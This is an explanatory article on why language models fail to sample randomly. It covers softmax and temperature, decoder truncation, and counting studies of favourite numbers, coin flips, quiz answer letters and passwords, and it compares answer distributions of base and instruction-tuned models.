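# Language models asked to choose at random: what they say and what they do

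## How a language model's answer is drawn

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece is likely to come next. People also ask these programs to make arbitrary choices, such as a raffle number, a coin flip or one of two restaurants, and the choices come out uneven. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 10, meaning that every number should be equally likely. A uniform choice would produce each number about 20 times, but GPT-4o answered 7 in 97 percent of the calls and never gave six of the ten numbers.

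Stating the odds is much easier for these models than following them. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities for an even spread over 1 to 5, or for a fair coin, its figures were almost exactly right. They did not run that test on 1 to 10. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, for a value from a uniform distribution over the digits 0 to 9. The summary of its reasoning gives each digit a 1/10 chance, and a few lines later it settles on 7. The prompt had already specified an even spread, so stating these odds took little skill. Why the answers fail to follow that spread depends on how a model produces them.

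### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token. The number "17" may be a single token in one vocabulary and two tokens, "1" and "7", in another. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) points out that "17" with a space in front of it is usually a different token from "17" without one.

At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

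$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

If "heads" and "tails" are the only possible tokens in a coin flip and the logit for heads is higher by 2, then at temperature 1 heads is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ times as likely as tails, a split of 88 percent to 12. Temperature 2 halves the gap to 1, so heads is 2.72 times as likely and the split is 73 to 27. Temperature 0.5 doubles the gap to 4, and the split becomes 98 to 2. Temperature 0 would mean dividing the logits by zero, so in practice it means always choosing the top token. No finite temperature makes this coin fair, because that would require a gap of zero.

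### The decoder

Everything after the logits is the work of the decoder, a program outside the network. It applies the temperature, may throw out unlikely tokens, and then draws one token. The usual way to throw tokens out is top-p truncation: the decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the rest, and scales up the survivors until they sum to 1. (Top-k is a cruder relative that keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.)

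These settings can remove all the randomness from a coin flip. Gu and colleagues ran Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, at its recommended settings, which include temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. With these settings, the gap of 2 in the last example grows to 3.33, and the probability of heads rises from 88 percent at temperature 1 to 96.6 percent. Because heads alone now exceeds 95 percent, the decoder drops tails, and the coin lands heads every time.

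The decoder uses a random number between 0 and 1 to draw a token. It lays the probabilities end to end, so that at temperature 1 heads covers 0 to 0.88 and tails covers the rest. A random number of 0.31 gives heads, and 0.93 gives tails. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the decoder draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

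The probability of an answer of several tokens is therefore the chance of its first token, times the chance of each later token given the ones before it, times the chance of stopping after the last one. This makes it harder to give every answer the same probability. If a vocabulary spells numbers digit by digit, a fair pick from 1 to 10 requires the network to put 20 percent on "1" as the first token, because both 1 and 10 begin with it, and 10 percent on each of the other eight digits. After a "1", it has to split its probability evenly between stopping and "0". Gu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for programs that choose actions. "Move left" and "move right" share their first token, so their probabilities can only be separated at the second token.

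### Why determinism is not the explanation

The network in a language model is a fixed function, so the same prompt gives the same logits, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The decoder supplies the randomness by sampling from the probabilities the network assigns. For a fair choice among ten answers, the network has to give each the same probability, which a fixed function can do on every call. Models' frequent choice of 7 is therefore not explained by the popular claim that computers are deterministic and so cannot be random.

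Determinism also doesn't prevent the decoder from drawing fairly. Ordinary software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a value called a seed and computes the rest by a fixed rule. Ansari analyzed such a generator, and one built for cryptography, in the same way as the language models. Over 200,000 draws, the seeded generator came within 0.0087 of a perfectly even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cryptographic one came within 0.0040.

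The popular explanation fits temperature 0, where even a network with nearly flat probabilities would return its top answer on every call. But Jang and colleagues made their 200 calls at temperature 1 with no truncation. With those settings, answers are drawn from the network's unchanged probabilities, so the 7s come from the network.

Whether a higher temperature can correct the skewed odds depends on the size of the logit gap. A 70/30 split between two answers corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, they measured a gap of 14.75. Shrinking that to 0.85 takes a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface stops at 2, where B would still turn up only about once in 1,600 calls. High temperatures also flatten the odds across the whole vocabulary, so tokens that make no sense at that point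 become more likely. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) reports that people rarely go above 1 because the text degrades. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10. Their models began to get the format of the answer wrong, and the numbers they did return still failed the statistical tests.

Truncation explains little of the unevenness at temperature 1. Ansari computed the probability of each number from 1 to 30 with and without top-p truncation at 0.95. Truncation moved a median of 3.5 percent of the probability from some numbers to others.

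### Four things called "the odds"

Arguments about this subject often go wrong because "the odds" can mean any of four things. GPT-4o's 70/30 task gives a value for each.

| Term | What it refers to | GPT-4o on the 70/30 task |
|---|---|---|
| Requested odds | The probabilities the prompt asks for | A 70%, B 30% |
| Described odds | The probabilities the model writes out when someone asks it to state the distribution | A 70%, B 30% |
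| Answer distribution | The probability the network gives each possible answer to a fixed prompt, before any draw | B at roughly 1 in 2.5 million (from the logit gap) |
| Observed frequencies | How often each answer appears when the same prompt runs many times | A 200 times, B never |

When a model describes its odds, the decoder draws the characters "0.7" token by token, as in any other reply. These described odds are the easiest to misread because they look like a report on the answer distribution, but nothing in this process forces them to match the probabilities the network will produce when the prompt asks for a single A or B. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests that compares models with people, calls this kind of output a "verbalized distribution" and scores it separately from the distribution it gets by collecting the model's answers.

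The observed frequencies and the answer distribution are more closely related, but the decoder and chance can make them differ. Lopsided counts can come from a lopsided distribution in the network or from a decoder that has sharpened a flatter one, so Ansari computes the answer distribution directly. This works for models that answer immediately. Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning first, and as Gu and colleagues note, the model may already have chosen a number in that text. Probabilities measured after the reasoning then show only how firmly the model sticks to that choice. Computing the full answer distribution would mean accounting for every line of reasoning the model might have written, so researchers either count final answers or switch the reasoning off.

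### Measuring the distance

To put a number on the mismatch, several of these researchers use the total variation distance, or TV. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible answers,

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions of answers is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It equals the share of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other.

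When asked to flip a fair coin, GPT-4o returned heads in 85 percent of calls. Heads is 0.35 too high and tails is 0.35 too low, so half the sum of the differences is 0.35. For the numbers from 1 to 10, the answer 7 has a share of 0.97 instead of 0.10, an excess of 0.87. The other nine numbers together have 0.03 instead of 0.90, and since each falls short, their shortfalls also add up to 0.87. Half the sum of the differences is therefore 0.87.

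The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the worst possible score depends on the number of options. A model that always gives the same answer scores $1 - 1/N$ against an even spread over $N$ answers, which is 0.5 for a coin and 0.9 for ten numbers. GPT-4o's score is 70 percent of the worst possible for the coin and about 97 percent for the number.

Chance also adds to the score. A fair generator asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 10 would on average show a TV of about 0.08 just from uneven counts, and a fair coin flipped 200 times would show about 0.03. Jang and colleagues tested the described odds by having ordinary software draw 200 answers from the probabilities GPT-4o had written down, and got a TV of 0.045 for the numbers 1 to 5 and 0.020 for the coin. Exactly correct probabilities would be expected to do no better.

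### Separate calls and lists

TV ignores the order of answers, so how a researcher collects them matters a great deal. A coin that alternates between heads and tails forever has a TV of 0, even though every flip after the first is predictable.

A researcher can run the same prompt many times in independent calls, where no run has access to the others' answers, or ask for a whole list in one reply. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, did both with the same models, asking either for 1,000 numbers at once or 1,000 times for exactly one. In a list, the network computes the next logits from text that includes the earlier entries, so it can correct imbalances as it goes. In an independent call, the model has no record of earlier answers to balance against, so to choose uniformly from 1 to 10 it has to put a tenth of the probability on each number in that one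 call.

A list can therefore have the right proportions even when its entries are predictable. If a model asked for two coin flips always writes heads and then tails, its pooled answers are exactly half heads, although anyone could predict every flip. Jang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o. When they asked it for lists of coin flips, the total variation distance (TV) was 0.45 for lists of one flip and 0.00 for lists of two. When they asked for twenty flips, the model tended to alternate, and the order barely changed from one list to the next. They conclude that the model writes a single sequence with the right proportions rather than making twenty random draws.

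Researchers can also repeat a question within one conversation, so that the model's input includes its earlier answers. *B-score* (2025) compares how often each answer appears in such a conversation with how often it appears across 30 separate conversations, and treats a lower share in the single conversation as a sign of bias.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text, only to continue that text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow requests and act as an assistant, using example replies and usually rewards for replies that people or automatic graders prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people have used.

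Base models and chat models need different prompts. A base model asked outright for a random number may continue with more questions, so Ansari showed the base models two worked examples (a number from 1 to 7, answered 4, and one from 1 to 12, answered 9) and let them continue the pattern. A chat model could open with a pleasantry, so Ansari began the chat models' replies with the word "Answer:". This kept the comparison fair, because both kinds were about to write a number when the measurement took place. In all 15 pairs that allowed a comparison, the instruction-tuned version was further from an even spread than its base model.

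## Asking for a random answer many times

The simplest way to test whether a model can choose at random is to send it the same prompt hundreds of times and count the answers. Most of the evidence comes from this method, because it works on any chat model a researcher can query, without access to the model's internals.

Even a fair generator gives uneven counts, so researchers usually run a goodness-of-fit test to tell bias from luck. The test produces a p-value, the probability that a fair generator would give counts at least as uneven as the observed ones. A p-value below 0.05, or below 0.01 in stricter work, counts as failing the test. Most of the p-values in this research are so small that luck can't plausibly explain the counts, so it is more informative to look at which answers come up too often and what changes them.

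### An early demonstration

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked two OpenAI models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Neither the 510 answers from ChatGPT-4 nor the 200 from Codex, a model for writing code, were close to evenly spread.

They then ran a more controlled version on LLaMa, a family of base models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned relative of the smallest LLaMa. The prompt described the task and included up to ten truly random examples. Larger models came closer to an even spread, more examples helped, and instruction tuning increased the error. The largest models did quite well when the prompt held many examples. But the results varied a good deal with the particular examples used, which wouldn't happen if a model were following the requested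 odds.

In a harder task, models had to write short sentences such as "the cat liked the dog" from a small grammar that sets the probability of each word. Every model struggled to do better than distributions that Renda and colleagues had picked at random.

### Favorite numbers

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) sent the same request for a random number to six models: DeepSeek-R1 (the 14-billion-parameter version), Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. He made 100 independent calls to each model for every combination of seven languages, six temperatures and three ranges, for a total of 75,600 calls.

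When models were asked for a number from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 in nearly every setting, and GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 gave it in about 80 percent of their calls. For 1 to 5, the usual answer was 3, and 1 and 5 rarely appeared. For 1 to 100, the models kept choosing a few numbers, mostly 37, 42, 47 and 73. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 chose numbers below 20 or above 90, and they did so rarely.

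DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when choosing a number from 1 to 100, it sometimes listed as many as 40 candidates. Its answers were more varied than those of most models, but still far from evenly distributed.

Jang and colleagues later counted GPT-4o's favorites across five kinds of answer, with 200 calls for each.

| Request | Favored answer | Share of calls | Share if fair |
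|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number, 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter, A to Z | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |
| Decimal, 0 to 1 | near 0.55 | standard deviation 0.11 | standard deviation 0.29 |

Banning the favorite number doesn't even out the answers. When Jang and colleagues added "Do not pick 42" to the prompt, GPT-4o answered 37 in 52 percent of calls, so the unevenness isn't tied to one token. GPT-4o was first released in 2024, and these exact figures may not hold for current models. Five other instruction-tuned model families showed the same pattern on the 1 to 100 task, with favorites of 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

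More recent models don't do noticeably better. Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Pro, making 1,024 independent calls for each target. For the digits 0 to 9, the p-value was below $10^{-300}$ for three of the four models, including both Geminis. Qwen3 with reasoning switched off answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

Both Coronado-Blázquez and Gu and colleagues trace favorites such as 7 and 42 to the text the models learned from. Counting the answers can't confirm this. Coronado-Blázquez concludes that the models have picked up which numbers people give when asked for a random one. If the models simply repeated the most common numbers in their training text, he argues, they would mostly answer 1, the most common leading digit in many kinds of data. But one of Jang's models did favor 1, and so did Gemini 2.0 when the prompt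 was in Japanese and the range was 1 to 5.

### Beyond even spreads

A model that fails to choose evenly could still sample correctly from other distributions. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-pro, on 15 distributions, from a weighted coin and the normal (bell-shaped) curve to distributions with very long tails. They made 1,000 independent calls to each model per distribution, at temperature 1 with no truncation.

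Ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions. The other, Llama-4-Scout, passed only on the weighted coin, which should come up 1 in 70 percent of flips and 0 in the rest.

With 1,000 answers, the test can detect small errors, so it is hard to pass. A coin with a 70 percent target would fail if it landed on 1 in 74 percent of flips. The size of the errors therefore matters more than the number of failures, and many of the errors were large. Zhao and colleagues measured them with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the answers would have to move to match the target. On the weighted coin, a model that answered 1 every time would score about 0.30. Six of the models scored 0.31 or 0.32, so they almost certainly answered 1 every time. On decimals between 0 and 1, the typical score was about 0.15, while a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

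The same thing happens when the random choice is part of an ordinary writing task. Zhao and colleagues asked each of six models to write 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, to be used as image generator prompts. The instructions specified exact proportions for gender and ethnicity, a normal distribution for height, and an even split among seven coat colors.

Llama-3.3 described 96 percent of its people as wearing green coats. GPT-4o described 75 percent of its people as men when the target was 49.5 percent, and none as Hispanic when the target was 20 percent. Heights varied too little in every model, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 5.6 cm instead of the 10 cm specified in the prompt.

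These four requests might interfere with one another, so Zhao and colleagues also tested them one at a time on five models. Of the 20 results, only DeepSeek's on gender passed.

### What temperature changes

Temperature changes the counts much more for some models than for others. Coronado-Blázquez tested temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. When prompted in Chinese for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini gave one value at 0.1 and six different values at 2.0. About 10 to 15 percent of its responses at 2.0 also contained nonsense after the number. Gemini 2.0's answers also changed with temperature, while those of Mistral and Llama 3.1 hardly changed.

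That last result is strange because temperature divides every logit gap. A 70/30 split at temperature 1 should become more lopsided than 4,000 to 1 at temperature 0.1, so a model shouldn't give a varied mix of answers at 0.1 and much the same mix at 2.0. Coronado-Blázquez suggests that the models differ in their training or in how they generate tokens. It is also possible that the temperature setting never took effect for some of them. He ran Mistral and Llama 3.1 on local software, while Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini ran on their companies' servers.

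His summary score makes comparisons across temperatures even harder. He combines several measures of variety into a "randomness index" and divides it by the square root of the temperature, reasoning that models should give more varied answers at higher temperatures. The same set of answers therefore scores about 4.5 times higher at a temperature of 0.1 than at 2.0, so the raw counts are a better guide than the index.

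Gu and colleagues varied Qwen3's decoder settings one at a time, with temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1 and several values of top-k. When the target was a uniform distribution, the p-values stayed near zero at every setting. When it was a normal distribution, the highest p-value was $7 \times 10^{-8}$, at temperature 1.8. The same answers were favored at both ends of the temperature range, and Qwen3-8B still gave 5 and 7 too often at temperature 2. Because they changed only one setting at a time, truncation still removed unlikely answers during the temperature test.

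Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Google's Gemma-3 at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. On the weighted coin, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.31 at temperature 1 to 0.21 at 1.2. Gemma-3's error stayed at 0.32 at every temperature, which suggests a much wider logit gap.

### The language of the prompt

Coronado-Blázquez found large differences between languages in how models answered the same request, though a model that followed the requested odds would give the same spread in every language. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 10 at temperature 2.0, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 on every call. It answered 7 on 92 percent of calls in Hindi, 80 in Russian, 57 in French, 54 in Spanish and 34 in Japanese. For some models, the most common answer also changed with the language, becoming 5 for DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese and 8 for Llama 3.1 in Chinese and Russian.

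In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in a wider set of tasks. Their benchmark, RandomBench, has 100 text prompts and 100 prompts with images, each asking for a random choice among options with nothing to tell them apart. They ran every prompt 50 times on seven models at temperature 1, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

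Qwen 3.6 Plus answered heads in 32 percent of English trials, 74 percent of Chinese ones, 46 percent of French ones and 28 percent of Spanish ones. Grok 4 Fast answered heads in 34 percent of English trials and 72 percent of Spanish ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails almost every time in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French.

In 50 flips, a fair coin will often give anywhere from 36 to 64 percent heads, so GPT 5.1's 54 percent in Chinese and Qwen's 46 percent in French are both consistent with a fair coin. These results don't show that the models are fair, and GPT 5.1 gave heads 84 percent of the time in English.

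A model's answer probabilities can change when a prompt is translated, because the translation is a different string of tokens and the network computes new logits from it. Nothing in that computation forces two strings with the same meaning to produce the same probabilities.

### The order of the options and the answers to quizzes

Even within one language, the order in which a prompt lists its options can change the most common answer. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, the most common answer was "up". When they listed the options as up, down, left, right and fire, the most common answers were "left" and "right". The third option was among the most common answers both times, so position seems to matter more than the word.

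Changing the labels doesn't remove the bias either. Zheng and colleagues replaced the labels A, B, C and D with shapes, Greek letters or random tags, and the answers clustered on certain new labels, often more heavily than before.

They also showed the models a row of four roses, identical except for a blur on one that was too faint for a casual viewer to notice, and asked them to pick one at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English trials and in all 50 Chinese ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the blur biased the choice toward that rose. But the blurred rose was third in the row, so these counts can't separate the effect of the blur from a habit of choosing the third item.

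Gu and colleagues had Gemini models write a question with four options and mark the correct one. The models made C the correct answer far too often. This is a practical problem for multiple-choice quizzes, because a test-taker who notices that the right answer is usually C can score well without knowing the subject.

Zhao and colleagues ran a stricter test. They asked six models for 1,000 medical questions each, one per call, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. All six failed:

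- GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 54.6 percent of its correct answers at C and 4.5 percent at A.
- GPT-4o put 46.8 percent at B and 5.5 percent at D.

The favored letter therefore depends on the model, and "always guess C" wouldn't work against every machine-written quiz.

### Lists and answers that can see earlier ones

Models do much better when they can see their earlier answers. Zhao and colleagues also asked their 11 models for 1,000 numbers in a single reply, and the models passed 18 of 165 tests, up from 1 with independent calls. GPT-4o did best, passing on 6 of the 15 distributions after failing on all of them in independent calls. For decimals between 0 and 1, the typical error dropped from about 0.15 to about 0.01. The models improve because they can use the earlier entries to correct imbalances as the list grows.

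Gu and colleagues separated the effect of seeing earlier answers from the effect of writing a list. They asked Gemini-2.5-Pro for one digit from 0 to 9 at a time, and added to each new prompt either all of the model's earlier answers or only the last one.

With the full history, the counts were reasonably even, but the model repeated recent values less often than a fair generator would. A fair generator repeats its last digit one time in ten, because each draw is independent of the one before.

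With only the last answer in the prompt, the counts were badly uneven again, and the answers alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. This is expected if the model has a strong preference for 7 and a tendency to avoid repeats. It moves to a low number when the prompt shows a 7, and can then return to 7 without repeating the last answer.

When asked for 1,024 values in one reply, models were non-random in a different way. The counts were sometimes close to even, but in some lists the values repeated every ten entries, so anyone who had seen the first ten could predict the rest. The chance that a fair generator's next ten digits exactly copy its last ten is one in ten billion.

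When a model starts a list, it has no earlier entries to guide its choice. Gu and colleagues compared many separate lists and found that the first and second entries didn't follow the requested odds. Lists meant to follow a normal curve always began with numbers from a very narrow range. The models also often wrote the wrong number of values.

Making the list longer doesn't keep reducing the error either. Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for between 50 and 2,000 values. The error fell at first, then rose steadily after about 1,000 entries. They describe two opposing effects: a longer history makes correction possible, but drift builds up as the model continues from its own text.

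Renda and colleagues had found the reverse in 2023, with independent answers beating lists. Their setup explains much of the difference. Their prompts contained up to ten genuinely random examples, so even the independent answers had good examples to continue from. They computed the independent results from the network's probabilities at temperature 1, but generated the lists at temperature 0.8 with truncation and a repetition penalty, which distorts the distribution of answers. The smaller models of the time also tended to get stuck when writing long lists. Renda and colleagues warned that lists might win with a stronger model and better settings.

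### PINs and passwords

Repeated answers are most harmful when the answer is supposed to be secret. Zheng and colleagues asked seven models for a random four-digit PIN. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly gave the same PIN in both English and Chinese, while most of the others scored above 0.87 on an index that runs from 0 for a single repeated answer to 1 for a perfectly even spread.

Each model gave only 50 answers, out of 10,000 possible PINs. Zheng and colleagues must have calculated the high scores in some other way than by the formula they give for the index, because by that formula 50 answers can't score above 0.42 even if all of them are different. The scores are good evidence that Claude repeated itself and that most of the other models seldom did. They don't show that the others' PINs were hard to guess, because a model could give 50 different PINs and still draw them all from a small,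 predictable group.

In 2026, the security firm Irregular tested a more everyday kind of random choice, passwords written by chat assistants and coding agents. The evidence is informal, since the company ran its own tests on small samples, and most of the figures below come from press coverage. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* concludes that passwords written directly by a model look strong but are fundamentally insecure. The firm says these passwords are already in use, sometimes without anyone noticing, because coding agents write them into software instead of calling a proper password generator.

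According to ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn*, Claude produced only 30 different passwords in 50 attempts, one of them 18 times. GPT-5.2's passwords varied more, but nearly all began with "v", and almost half of those continued with "Q". Thubron's *AI-generated passwords are surprisingly easy to crack, researchers find* identifies the Claude model as Opus 4.6 and adds that its passwords usually began with "G7".

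NDTV's *Using An AI-Generated Password?* gives different figures for Claude, with 23 distinct passwords out of 50 and a different most common one, which appeared 10 times. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of Claude or different batches. The exact counts are uncertain, but both sets show heavy repetition. NDTV also reports that Sky News verified the findings and got a similarly structured password from Claude.

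Thubron also mentions that none of the 50 passwords contained the same character twice. Random passwords often repeat characters: with about 70 to choose from, only about one random 16-character password in six would have no repeats, so 50 in a row would be essentially impossible by chance. A password is a short list of characters in a single reply, and the model avoids repeats here just as it does in lists of digits.

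Security researchers measure a password's strength in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. ITPro reports that Irregular estimated roughly 27 bits for the models' passwords, compared with 98 for a typical random 16-character password. At 27 bits, an attacker needs about 134 million guesses, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds. An attacker who knew which model had written the password might do far better. If one password accounts for 18 of 50 attempts, trying it first would work about a third of the time.

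TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* quotes Irregular's researchers, who call the weakness "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". Fifty passwords per model are too few to establish this, although it agrees with the temperature experiments on numbers. The claim applies only to passwords that the model writes itself, since an assistant can also run an ordinary password generator.

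### What counting cannot show

You can't tell from counts alone how much of a bias comes from the network and how much from the decoder. Suppose a network gives 7 a 50 percent chance and splits the rest evenly among the other nine digits. With Qwen3's recommended temperature of 0.6, the decoder raises the chance of 7 to 81 percent. Truncation at 0.95 then removes two of the other digits, and the chance of 7 rises to about 85 percent. Someone who saw only the counts would conclude that the network was much more biased toward 7 than it is, and that it gave two of the digits no chance.

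Users of a finished product know even less about how the network's output became the answer. Coronado-Blázquez asked Gemini for a number from 1 to 5 through both its app and its API, and got different results. The app tended to answer 3 in Spanish and 4 in English. He couldn't tell whether the app used a different temperature, a different model version or extra processing.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by controlling the settings. Zhao and colleagues used temperature 1 with no truncation, so the failures they counted point to the network, provided that the companies' servers applied those settings.

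Counting answers also can't measure small probabilities precisely. An answer that never appears in 200 calls could still have a true probability as high as about 1.5 percent. In the 70/30 task, GPT-4o answered A 200 times in a row, but a network that gave B a 1 percent chance could easily have done the same. A small rise in temperature would make that network sometimes answer B, but would have no noticeable effect on GPT-4o. Distinguishing the two cases requires the probabilities themselves.

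## Reading the probabilities before and after instruction tuning

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of every possible reply to a given prompt. A researcher who has the weights can therefore compute how likely the model is to answer 7 without sampling replies and counting them. Ansari did this for 18 lines of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In 15 of those lines, both a base model and its instruction-tuned version gave usable answers, so comparing the two shows how instruction tuning changed the probabilities.

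### Computing an answer distribution

The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and N, with nothing else in the reply. N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. For each integer, the calculation runs like this:

1. Write down the integer's spellings. Ansari used two, with and without a space in front.
2. Run the network on the prompt followed by one spelling, and read off the probability it gives each token of that spelling. Multiply these probabilities together.
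3. Multiply the result by the probability that the reply stops there.
4. Do the same for the other spelling and add the two results. The sum is the probability that the model answers with this integer and nothing more.
5. Once every integer from 1 to N has its sum, divide each by the total, so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, the first four steps are

$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S_n} p(\text{end} \mid q, s) \prod_{j=1}^{k_s} p(s_j \mid q, s_1 \dots s_{j-1})$$

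where $q$ is the prompt, $S_n$ holds the two spellings of $n$, and a spelling $s$ consists of the tokens $s_1$ to $s_{k_s}$. The factor with "end" is the stopping probability from step 3.

Without the stopping probability, the score for 1 would also include replies of 17. Suppose a vocabulary spells numbers digit by digit, and the network gives "1" a 50 percent chance of being the first token. After "1", it puts 20 percent on stopping and 40 percent on "7". After "17", it puts 95 percent on stopping. The answer 1 then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the answer 17 has 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.19. Without the stopping factor, 1 scores 0.50, which covers every reply that starts with a 1, and the replies of 17 are counted again in 17's own score of 0.20. Because the scores overlap, they can add up to more than 1, and comparing them makes no sense.

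Ansari counted the reply as stopped if the next token was an end marker or a line break. Including line breaks is a judgment call, since a chat model could write a number, start a new line and continue the reply. Ansari didn't rerun the calculation counting only end markers.

Dividing by the total in step 5 can hide how rarely a model replies with a bare number from 1 to 30. The base version of Mistral-7B had a total of only 0.027, so about 97 percent of its replies would have been something else. Yet after the division it looks like the most even model, with a TV of 0.061 from uniform. Ansari dropped any model with a total below 0.10 from the main comparison. This removed two pairs, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, whose tuned version almost never stopped after the number.

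As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from the tuned Qwen3-0.6B at temperature 0.7. The top answer, 15, had a calculated probability of 57.9 percent and made up 58.7 percent of the replies. The two figures agree well, but the check covers only one model in one setup. The method also misses unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens, such as "1" followed by "7" when the vocabulary has a single token for "17". Ansari didn't measure the probability of these alternatives, so the computed figures are a lower bound on the chance of each number.

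### What tuning did to the 15 pairs

Ansari compared the pairs on the range 1 to 30, where an even spread gives each number 3.3 percent and the largest possible TV is 0.967. The TV of Google's Gemma-3-4b changed the most, from 0.135 to 0.966. The base model's top answer was 5, with 6 percent, and 17 had 3.06 percent. After instruction tuning, 17 had 99.96 percent. Since no other number was above 3.3 percent, the TV equals the excess for 17, which is 0.9996 − 0.0333 = 0.966.

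Tuning multiplied the odds of 17 by roughly 80,000, from about 32 to 1 against in the base model to about 2,500 to 1 in favor in the tuned model. Someone who called the tuned model 200 times would have a 92 percent chance of seeing 17 every time, and couldn't tell a probability of 99.96 percent from one of 99 percent. The result doesn't depend much on Ansari having started the model's reply with "Answer:", since 17 still had a probability of 99.7 percent without that opening.

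Here are seven of the 15 pairs, all on the range 1 to 30:

| Model line | TV, base | TV, tuned | Top answer, base | Top answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
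| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The size of the change varies a lot. After tuning, SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, is still fairly even, while Gemma-3-4b is about as lopsided as a model can be. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts out as the most even base model in the comparison. Ansari's sign test gives odds of about 1 in 16,000 that all 15 pairs would move the same way by chance. The evidence is weaker than that because the test treats the pairs as independent and eight of them are Qwen models from one company, but 15 out of 15 is still unlikely to be luck.

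Tuning pushed different models toward different numbers. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 17.8 percent to 0.04 percent, while the probability of 15 rose to 99.3 percent. Only three of the 15 pairs had the same top answer before and after tuning. Ansari concludes that tuning causes the probability to concentrate, and that the number it concentrates on can't be predicted from the base model.

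That conclusion fits the range 1 to 30 better than it fits shorter ranges. For 1 to 10, 7 was already the top answer in 11 of 16 base models, and it was the top answer in 28 of 33 tests on tuned models (most tuned models took the test twice, with and without "Answer:"). For 1 to 5, the top answer was 3 in 13 of 16 base models and 30 of 33 tuned tests. So on short ranges, most base models already favor the number that tuning then makes more likely. On longer ranges the models agree less, and no number was the top answer in more than 42 percent of the tuned tests. Tuned models do tend to avoid some of the same kinds of number, such as round ones, and a comparison with people has to account for that.

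### Little of it comes from truncation

Ansari had the full distribution, so the effect of the decoder's rules could be calculated afterward. At temperature 1, the median effect of top-p truncation was small, and the largest was a 0.082 increase in TV. By comparison, instruction tuning raised Gemma-3-4b's TV by 0.831.

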